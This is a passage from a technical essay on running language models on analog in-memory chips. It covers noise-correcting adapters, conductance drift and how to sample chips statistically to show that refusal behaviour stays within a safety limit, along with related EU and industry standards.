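A developer who retrains a whole model has to rewrite the chip, and this creates new errors. Li, Ferro and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters*, avoid rewriting by adding a small digital correction to each layer:

output = x·W + x·A·B

where x is the input, W is the analog weight matrix, and A and B are two thin matrices that a digital processor multiplies exactly. For a layer with 512 inputs and 128 outputs, W has 65,536 weights, while A and B together have 5,120 if they are eight numbers wide. Training adjusts only A and B, with simulated errors in W.

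In simulation, analog noise reduced Llama-3.1-8B's score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, from 78.9 to 29.5 per cent, and adapters raised it to 67.7. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, with less noise, adapters raised the analog score from 38.0 to 70.7 per cent. Part of this gain came from training on the task, since the same kind of training also raised the digital model's score from 67.6 to 85.1. But the gap between analog and digital still fell from about 30 points to 14.

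The adapters learn from the general statistics of the noise, so every chip can use the same ones, but they can't cancel a particular chip's errors. Even adapters trained for one chip could remove only part of its errors, because they have only 5,120 numbers with which to correct 65,536 independent errors.

Li, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, put the adapters on analog arrays too. This removes most of the digital work but exposes the adapters to noise and coarse writing. If a device has 100 conductance steps and a training update is 0.3 of a step, the circuit would normally discard the update. Their method adds up these small updates in digital memory. After four updates of 0.3, the total is 1.2 steps, so the circuit writes one step and the remaining 0.2 stays in memory. The method also rescales the inputs so that a few very large values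 don't use up the converters' range.

On question answering with noisy inputs, Llama-3-8B scored 43.9 out of 100 with both techniques, 31.5 without the rescaling, and 30.3 without the adding up. These figures are for one of the two training algorithms tested. The main comparisons varied the noise in the inputs, so they give little evidence about fixed differences between chips.

Neither study reports refusals. Both train the adapters on tasks such as following instructions or answering questions, and further training can change refusals even without noise, as it did for the hardware-aware Llama. A model with new adapters therefore needs a new safety evaluation, even if nobody has reprogrammed the analog weights.

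### Running the sensitive steps digitally

A chip could also use its analog arrays only where errors are unlikely to matter. In *State-Dependent Hybrid Computing for Robust and Efficient LLaMA 3.2-1B Inference*, Adeseye, Adeseye and colleagues (2026) simulated a system that chooses between an exact digital path and a noisy path for each matrix multiplication. The system computes a weighted sum of the noise level, the length of the text so far, the size of the activations, and the model's uncertainty about the next token. If the sum exceeds a threshold, it runs the multiplication digitally.

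| Method | Perplexity | Same top token as the digital model | Assumed cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All digital | 18.4 | 100% | 3.00 |
| All noisy | 24.6 | 89.8% | 1.00 |
| Fixed split, 60% noisy | 21.7 | 93.4% | 1.80 |
| Adaptive split, 67% noisy | 19.9 | 96.2% | 1.65 |

In the cost column, a digital multiplication counts as three noisy ones, and moving data is left out. The noise was random, drawn anew for each output, and included no fixed errors that differ between chips.

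Using uncertainty looks promising for refusals, because the prompts most at risk are those where refusing and complying have similar scores. But the system used the noisy path more often for the feed-forward layers than for the query and key projections. Zong and colleagues found that the feed-forward layers hold most of what safety training adds, so thresholds tuned on perplexity might protect the wrong steps. The chip would also need an exact digital copy of every weight it might use digitally, which offsets some of the memory savings from analog storage.

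### How conductance drifts

In phase-change memory, conductance falls after writing according to a power law:

G(t) = G₀ × (t/t₀)^−ν

G₀ is the conductance at a reference time t₀ after writing, and the drift exponent ν sets how fast the conductance falls. The table shows three devices that each have a conductance of 20 microsiemens one minute after writing, with exponents chosen for illustration.

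| Time after writing | ν = 0.04 | ν = 0.05 | ν = 0.06 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 minute | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 1 day | 15.0 | 13.9 | 12.9 |
| 1 year | 11.8 | 10.4 | 9.1 |
| 1 year, multiplied by 1.93 | 22.8 | 20.0 | 17.5 |

The median device loses nearly half its conductance in a year. If every device lost the same fraction, the loss would be easy to correct. The chip could measure it by sending a fixed test input through the array soon after writing the weights and again later. If the total current had fallen to 52 per cent of its first value, multiplying every output by about 1.9 would restore the right answers. Engineers call this global drift compensation.

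The common factor leaves one device 14 per cent too high and another 12 per cent too low, as the last row shows. No common factor can fix both, and correcting them separately would mean measuring every device again. The common factor also multiplies any converter noise by 1.93, since that noise has not shrunk with the currents.

If the exponents have a standard deviation of σ_ν, the typical relative error after compensation is about

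σ_ν × ln(t/t₀)

With σ_ν = 0.01, the drift error is 7 per cent after a day and 13 per cent after a year, so more than half of the first year's error builds up on the first day. The variances of drift error and programming noise add, so programming noise of 15 per cent of a typical weight and drift error of 13 per cent combine to about 20 per cent.

### Accuracy over a simulated year

Büchel and colleagues simulated how up to a year of drift, together with programming and read noise, affects scores on two multiple-choice tests, MedQA (medical exam questions) and ARC-Challenge (difficult school science questions). Scores for Phi-3-mini are percentages, with standard deviations across ten simulated chips.

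| Test and version | Digital | 1 minute | 1 day | 1 month | 1 year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MedQA, unmodified | 52.9 | 43.5 ± 0.8 | 40.8 ± 0.9 | 35.8 ± 1.1 | 29.3 ± 1.1 |
| MedQA, hardware-aware | 49.7 | 45.9 ± 0.8 | 42.1 ± 1.0 | 38.0 ± 1.2 | 33.7 ± 1.1 |
| ARC-Challenge, unmodified | 84.6 | 82.4 ± 0.6 | 79.0 ± 0.4 | 72.7 ± 0.8 | 58.9 ± 3.8 |
| ARC-Challenge, hardware-aware | 84.5 | 83.4 ± 0.1 | 81.5 ± 0.5 | 76.8 ± 1.2 | 68.6 ± 1.2 |

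Hardware-aware training slows the decline in scores as the chip ages but doesn't stop it. After a year, the hardware-aware model scores well below the unmodified model on a freshly written chip. On ARC-Challenge, scores also vary more between chips as they age, and the unmodified model's standard deviation rises sixfold.

The unmodified model loses 3 points on ARC-Challenge between the first minute and the end of the first day, then 20 more over the rest of the year. Small errors probably lower the model's confidence in its answers before they change them. Refusal rates may also hold steady for weeks and then fall, so good early results wouldn't guarantee good later ones.

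Other simulations show much slower ageing. Li and colleagues applied global drift compensation and their digital adapters to MobileBERT, a small model that finds answers in a passage. Its score fell only from 89.1 to 85.4 out of 100 over ten years, and two larger BERT models lost less than a point. Büchel and colleagues don't mention compensation in their drift appendix, which may explain part of the difference. Finding an answer in a passage is also easier than recalling medical knowledge.

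Adapters can recover some of the loss later without rewriting the analog weights. When Li and colleagues reduced the converters from 8 to 6 bits, MobileBERT's ten-year score dropped to 60.8, and retraining the adapters raised it to 74.2.

### Retention in resistive memory

RRAM devices also change after writing, but the main problem is that some move up and others down. In *ReRAM-aware Model Finetuning addressing I-V Non-linearity and Retention Errors*, Lin, Kundu and colleagues (2026) model the variance of a stored weight as growing with the logarithm of time. Global compensation can't correct this scatter because there is no common shift.

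Their devices' conductance varies less when it is high, so they store each weight in a pair of devices with at least one set to maximum conductance. For a weight of zero, both devices are set to the maximum rather than the minimum. By their fitted formula, this makes the typical error of a zero weight after 20 hours about six times smaller, though higher conductances also draw more current. They then train the model with a penalty on the weights that would vary most.

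With a weak version of that penalty, a small image network's simulated accuracy was 3 points below the digital model's after about five hours. The gap took more than 30 months to reach 3 points with a strong penalty, but the network started out less accurate. Lin and colleagues also tested question answering, but not refusals.

Measurements on physical devices are more encouraging, at least for small networks. In *Forward-only learning in memristor arrays with month-scale stability*, Renaudineau, Diallo and colleagues (2026) set 3,456 RRAM devices to conductances between 16 and 100 microsiemens and left them. The conductance of 94.1 per cent of the devices had changed by less than 3 microsiemens after 8 days, and of 90.7 per cent after 90 days. Classifiers they trained on such devices to recognise four species of bear kept their accuracy for at least a month.

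These devices were probably so stable because of how the researchers programmed them. Each pulse, below one volt, slightly dissolved an existing conducting filament. Conventional write-verify often grows the filament to the target instead, and a classifier programmed that way lost nearly 3 points of accuracy in a 25-hour test of repeated reading. However, the gentler method controls only the direction of each change, not its exact size, so it suits a network that learns on the chip but isn't a ready way to copy a finished chat model.

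Even among the stable devices, a minority changed much more than the rest. If 9.3 per cent of devices changed conductance by more than 3 microsiemens within three months, that would be about 186 million devices in a chip with a billion weights and two devices per weight.

### How long does a first-day result last?

No published study has measured how long refusal behavior stays stable as an analog chip ages. For phase-change chips, drift simulations suggest days rather than months. Even the hardware-aware Phi-3-mini lost about 4 to 5 points on both tests between the first day and the end of the first month. Behavior on an RRAM chip might stay stable for several weeks, but the physical evidence for that comes from small classifiers.

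Waiting a day before the first test also makes its result last longer. Under the power law, the drift error that remains after compensation more than triples between the first hour and the end of the first year, but it grows by only about 80 per cent between the end of the first day and the end of the year.

Drift follows the logarithm of time, so a reasonable schedule is to retest each time the chip's age has grown tenfold, at about 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 days, and sooner if refusals have begun to fall. Developers could check this schedule before selling any chips by running a refusal test after a simulated month and a simulated year of drift. Büchel and colleagues already have a drift simulation and a refusal test, so the main work would be to combine them.

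Some events should trigger a retest whatever the chip's age:

- The operator rewrites any of the analog weights.
- The developer changes the adapters, or the thresholds that send steps to the digital path.
- The operator recalibrates the columns or changes the drift compensation, since a wrong scale factor affects many weights together.
- The chip runs at a temperature outside the range of the earlier tests.
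- A routine check with known inputs shows larger errors than at the last safety test, or a column that has failed.

The last check can be run every day because it compares numbers and needs no prompts or judge. It would detect a chip that is ageing unusually fast, but it can't replace the scheduled refusal tests, because refusals can weaken while the errors stay normal in size.

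## How many chips must be tested to make a claim about all of them?

A company that sells analog chips by the thousand is unlikely to run a full safety evaluation on every one, and even less likely to repeat it as each chip ages. It will probably test some chips and draw a conclusion about the rest. It can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that at least a share *q* of programmed chips meets the safety limit, but not that every chip does. The limit might be to refuse 75 per cent of a list of harmful requests, as in the earlier examples. If every chip in a random sample passes, 59 chips are enough to support a *q* of 95 per cent, and 299 are enough for 99 per cent.

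### Prompts and chips are separate samples

An evaluator samples prompts from everything users might ask, and chips from everything the factory might produce. Suppose that *n* chips all answer the same *m* prompts. The average refusal rate then estimates the rate for all chips and all prompts, with a variance of at most

σ_chip² / n + p(1 − p) / m

where σ_chip is the standard deviation of the refusal rate between chips and *p* is the average refusal rate. Only more chips reduce the first term, and only more prompts reduce the second.

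The table applies this to the unmodified Phi-3-mini in the ten-draw test by Büchel and colleagues, where *p* was 73.3 per cent and σ_chip was 6.7 points. All errors are standard errors in percentage points, and the total error is the square root of the sum of the squares of its two parts.

| Chips | Prompts | Error from chips | Error from prompts | Total error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 200 | 6.7 | 3.1 | 7.4 |
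| 1 | 20,000 | 6.7 | 0.3 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 200 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| 100 | 200 | 0.7 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

With one chip, a hundred times as many prompts barely reduces the total error, because they only measure that chip more precisely. (The 6.7 is probably a little high, since some of the spread may depend on which 200 prompts were on the list. The true spread between chips could be as low as 5.9 points.)

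The number of prompts also affects the verdict on each chip. If the 75 per cent limit applies to harmful requests in general, and not only to those on the list, a chip slightly below the limit could pass by luck. To be 95 per cent confident that a chip meets the limit, an evaluator with 200 prompts should require at least 161 refusals, or 80.5 per cent.

### When every tested chip passes

Suppose that a share *f* of all programmed chips would fail the test. A randomly chosen chip passes with probability 1 − *f*, so *n* of them all pass with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*. The 95 per cent bound is the value of *f* at which this probability is 5 per cent:

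(1 − f)^n = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If *n* randomly chosen chips all pass, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the share of chips that would fail is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). If the true share were any larger, *n* passes in a row would happen less than one time in 20. After one pass the limit is 95 per cent, so testing one chip supports almost no claim about the others. The limit falls to 26 per cent after ten passes, 5 per cent after 59 and 1 per cent after 299. For large samples it is close to 3/*n*.

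The bound requires a random sample of the chips that the claim covers. It doesn't depend on the model's size or on the shape of the distribution of refusal rates.

Good products often fail a test that requires every sampled chip to pass. If only 1 per cent of all chips are below the limit, a random sample of 59 contains at least one of them 45 per cent of the time.

### When some chips fail

The Clopper-Pearson bound extends the same reasoning to samples with failures. If *k* of *n* chips fail, the bound is the value of *f* at which the probability of seeing *k* or fewer failures is 5 per cent:

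Σ C(n, i) · f^i · (1 − f)^(n − i) = 0.05, summed over i from 0 to k

C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* of the *n* chips fail. For each test result, the table gives the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the share of all chips that fail.

| Chips tested | None fails | One fails | Two fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 26% | 39% | 51% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 7.8% | 10.3% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.1% |
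| 2,995 | 0.10% | 0.16% | 0.21% |

To support a *q* of 95 per cent, a company must test 93 chips if it allows one failure, or 124 if it allows two. It must choose how many failures to allow before it starts testing. Suppose it tests 59 chips, sees one failure, and then tests 34 more to reach 93. If exactly 5 per cent of chips are bad, the chance of wrongly passing the product rises from about 5 to 7.5 per cent, because the product has a second chance to pass.

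### Why an average with an error bar isn't enough

Two products can have the same average refusal rate but very different shares of unsafe chips. Suppose every chip of one product refuses 80 per cent of harmful requests. In another product, 95 per cent of chips refuse 82 per cent of the requests and the other 5 per cent refuse only 42 per cent, so the average is also 80 per cent. A test of 100 chips would typically measure the second product's average to within about 0.9 points. That small error would look reassuring, even though one chip in 20 is far below the limit.

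Chen and colleagues used Clopper-Pearson bounds to study random weight changes. They also kept the average safety score separate from the share of directions that leave the score unchanged.

The standard deviation between chips helps in estimating how many would fail, but ten draws are too few to measure it precisely. The earlier bell-curve estimate was that about 1 per cent of hardware-aware Phi-3-mini chips would miss a limit of 75 per cent. With only ten draws, the 95 per cent upper bound on that share is about 11 per cent. Without the bell-curve assumption, the bound is 26 per cent even if all ten chips passed. Büchel and colleagues published only the average and the standard deviation, so readers can't count how many passed. Publishing every chip's score would fix this without further testing.

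### Comparing each reply with the digital model's

An evaluator can detect changes with fewer prompts by giving the chip and the digital model the same prompts and counting lost refusals prompt by prompt, as Xu and colleagues did for compressed caches. This works because most prompts get the same verdict from both, so differences in difficulty between prompts cancel out. Suppose the digital model refuses 82 per cent of harmful requests and a chip refuses 73.3 per cent. Two separate lists need about 180 prompts each before the difference is twice its standard error. If the chip loses refusals on 10 per cent of prompts and gains them on 1.3 per cent, a shared list of about 56 prompts gives the same precision.

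The exact bound also applies to prompts. If a chip refuses all of 59 requests chosen at random from those the digital model refuses, the evaluator can be 95 per cent confident that the chip would refuse at least 95 per cent of such requests. Testing prompts that the digital model only narrowly refuses would be more sensitive, but it would overstate the loss of refusals on ordinary prompts, so it is better for finding altered chips than for estimating how often those chips comply.

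Some apparent changes between the digital model and the chip have causes other than the stored weights. Both should always pick the most likely token, which rules out random token choices, as the models did in Xu and colleagues' tests. Repeating a prompt shows whether read noise changed the reply. The judge can also make mistakes. WildGuard, the automatic judge Xu and colleagues used, agreed with a second automatic judge on 93 per cent of replies. If a judge mislabels several replies in a hundred, a person should check the apparent changes before the factory rejects a chip.

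### Simulated chips, a sample, or every chip

A company can apply these methods to simulated chips, to a sample of physical chips, or to every chip it makes. The table compares an example of each. The first two examples use all 450 XSTest prompts, with replies of up to 512 tokens.

| Test | Cost | Claim if all pass | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 299 simulated chips | up to 69 million tokens | at least 99% of chips pass, if the noise model is right | hardware errors that the noise model leaves out |
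| 59 physical chips | 59 programmed chips, about 26,600 replies to grade | at least 95% of chips like those sampled pass | rarer bad chips, later production lots, ageing |
| 50 prompts on every chip | 50,000 replies per thousand chips | no chip has lost a large share of its refusals | small losses, and losses on other kinds of request |

Simulation is the cheapest way to test many chips, at least for small models, and importance sampling can sometimes reduce the number of draws needed. But a bound from simulation applies only to chips that match the noise model. In simulations by Büchel and colleagues, doubling the measured noise reduced the unmodified Phi-3-mini's average accuracy from 62.9 to 33.6 per cent, so an error in the assumed noise level could matter far more than the difference between 59 and 299 draws.

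Even on digital hardware, a simulation can underestimate how many refusals a model loses to rounding. Xu and colleagues simulated rounding a Qwen model's cache to 8 bits, and only 0.2 per cent of its refusals disappeared. When they ran the model in vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, 7.1 per cent disappeared with one 8-bit format and 30.3 per cent with another. They attribute the gap to the number format. The simulation used evenly spaced values, whereas vLLM stored floating-point numbers, which use some of their 8 bits for scale and so have fewer for precision.

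A developer can check an analog simulation against physical chips in stages:

1. Write the model onto a few chips, read the conductances back, and compare the errors with the noise model. This should include stuck devices and any errors shared along a column or across a core.
2. Load the conductances measured on one chip into the simulator, and compare the simulator's replies with that chip's own, prompt by prompt. Large differences would point to something other than the stored weights, such as the converters or the wires.
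3. Run the refusal test on more physical chips and compare their scores with those of the simulated ones.

In the third stage, if the simulation is accurate, about one physical chip in 20 should score below its fifth percentile. If four or more of 20 chips do, the simulation probably predicts too few low scores, since that would happen by chance only about 1.6 per cent of the time. But testing 20 chips gives the standard deviation between chips only to within about 16 per cent, so it could reveal a spread twice as large as predicted but probably not one 20 per cent larger.

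A sample of physical chips includes errors that nobody thought to simulate, but how the company chooses the sample matters a great deal. The car industry samples from several production lots. Power Integrations' *InnoSwitch3-AQ Family AEC-Q100 Qualification Report*, which follows a common standard for chips in cars, describes a test of 30 chips from each of three lots, in which none of the 90 failed. If chips fail independently, up to 3.3 per cent of all chips could still fail. If whole lots tend to be good or bad, the effective sample size is closer to three than to 90, and up to 63 per cent of lots could be bad even though all three tested lots were good.

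Rewriting the weights on one chip ten times gives ten samples of programming noise but only one sample of manufacturing defects. If one copy of a model fills 16 chips, the whole set counts as one sample.

A sample also can't demonstrate extremely low failure rates. Jackson writes in *Achieve 0 ppm In Your Automotive Testing* that carmakers expect their suppliers to ship parts with zero failures per million. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one chip in a million fails, a supplier would have to test about three million chips with no failures. Suppliers therefore also screen every part. Jackson describes part average testing, in which the manufacturer measures how a property varies between parts and rejects outliers. Power Integrations' report lists this screening for every unit in every lot, in addition to the tests on samples.

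A factory could screen analog chips for lost refusals in the same way. Suppose it tests each chip on 50 prompts that the digital model refuses, a typical chip loses 4 per cent of those refusals, and the factory rejects any chip that loses seven or more. It would reject fewer than 1 per cent of typical chips and more than 99 per cent of chips that lose 30 per cent of their refusals. But about 77 per cent of chips that lose 10 per cent would still pass. Xu and colleagues add prompts when the result is too uncertain to support a decision. A factory could do the same for chips near the cut-off, as long as it sets the cut-off for both stages in advance.

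The three methods work best together. Simulation can predict which prompts are most sensitive and how much chips will vary. A sample of physical chips can then test those predictions, and a short test on every chip can find outliers the sample misses.

### What existing rules require

The European Union's rules come closest to requiring tests of the version that users get. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers of the most advanced models can meet the safety obligations of the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists IBM, which designed several of the analog chips described earlier, as a signatory. The code's safety chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", so it probably wouldn't cover models as small as Phi-3-mini or Llama-3.2-1B.

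Several of its provisions could apply to analog chips:

- In the code, "model" covers all the versions that together create the risk, including versions "used widely". The examples are versions with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards.
- Developers' risk assessments should take account of the computing resources available when the model runs, as far as they can reasonably foresee them.
- Evaluations must have external validity, meaning that their results can stand in for the model's behaviour outside the test. A developer can show this by documenting how the test conditions differ from real use.
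- Developers must update their report to the EU's AI Office if the model's behaviour changes materially, or if new developments seriously undermine the external validity of earlier evaluations.

A developer who evaluated only the digital model and then deployed it on analog chips would struggle to meet the requirement for external validity without evidence about the chips. However, Samwald and colleagues don't mention variation between chips. They recommend "large enough sample sizes" and repeated tests in different environments, but don't say how many chips or copies to test. They also let developers give outside evaluators access by publishing the weights or providing hardware. For an analog product, evaluators who had only the published weights could test only the digital model or simulated chips.

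The code also lets a developer skip some requirements for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. This shortcut suits analog chips badly. The new model must score no more than negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks, and noise usually lowers capability scores, so a noisy chip could meet this condition while refusing less often. Another condition rules out known differences, including in safeguards, that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk. Measuring weaker refusals on the chips would therefore prevent a developer from using the shortcut, but a developer who had never tested the chips might still be able to use it.

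Standards for chips address hardware errors and sampling more directly, but for other purposes. The specification ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024) covers AI in road vehicles, and its published summary includes unsafe behaviour caused by "random hardware errors of AI elements". Programming noise might count as such an error, but in functional safety the term usually means a component failing in operation rather than the normal variation between working chips, which the summary doesn't mention. The electrical standards body IEC (2021) gives guidelines for testing the reliability of integrated circuits and lets manufacturers calculate their own sample sizes. Those guidelines concern whether the circuits keep working and don't cover whether a language model running on them refuses harmful requests.

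As far as their published text shows, none of these documents sets a minimum share of chips that must behave safely. For now, a company deploying a chat model on analog chips would have to choose *q*, the confidence level and the refusal limit itself.
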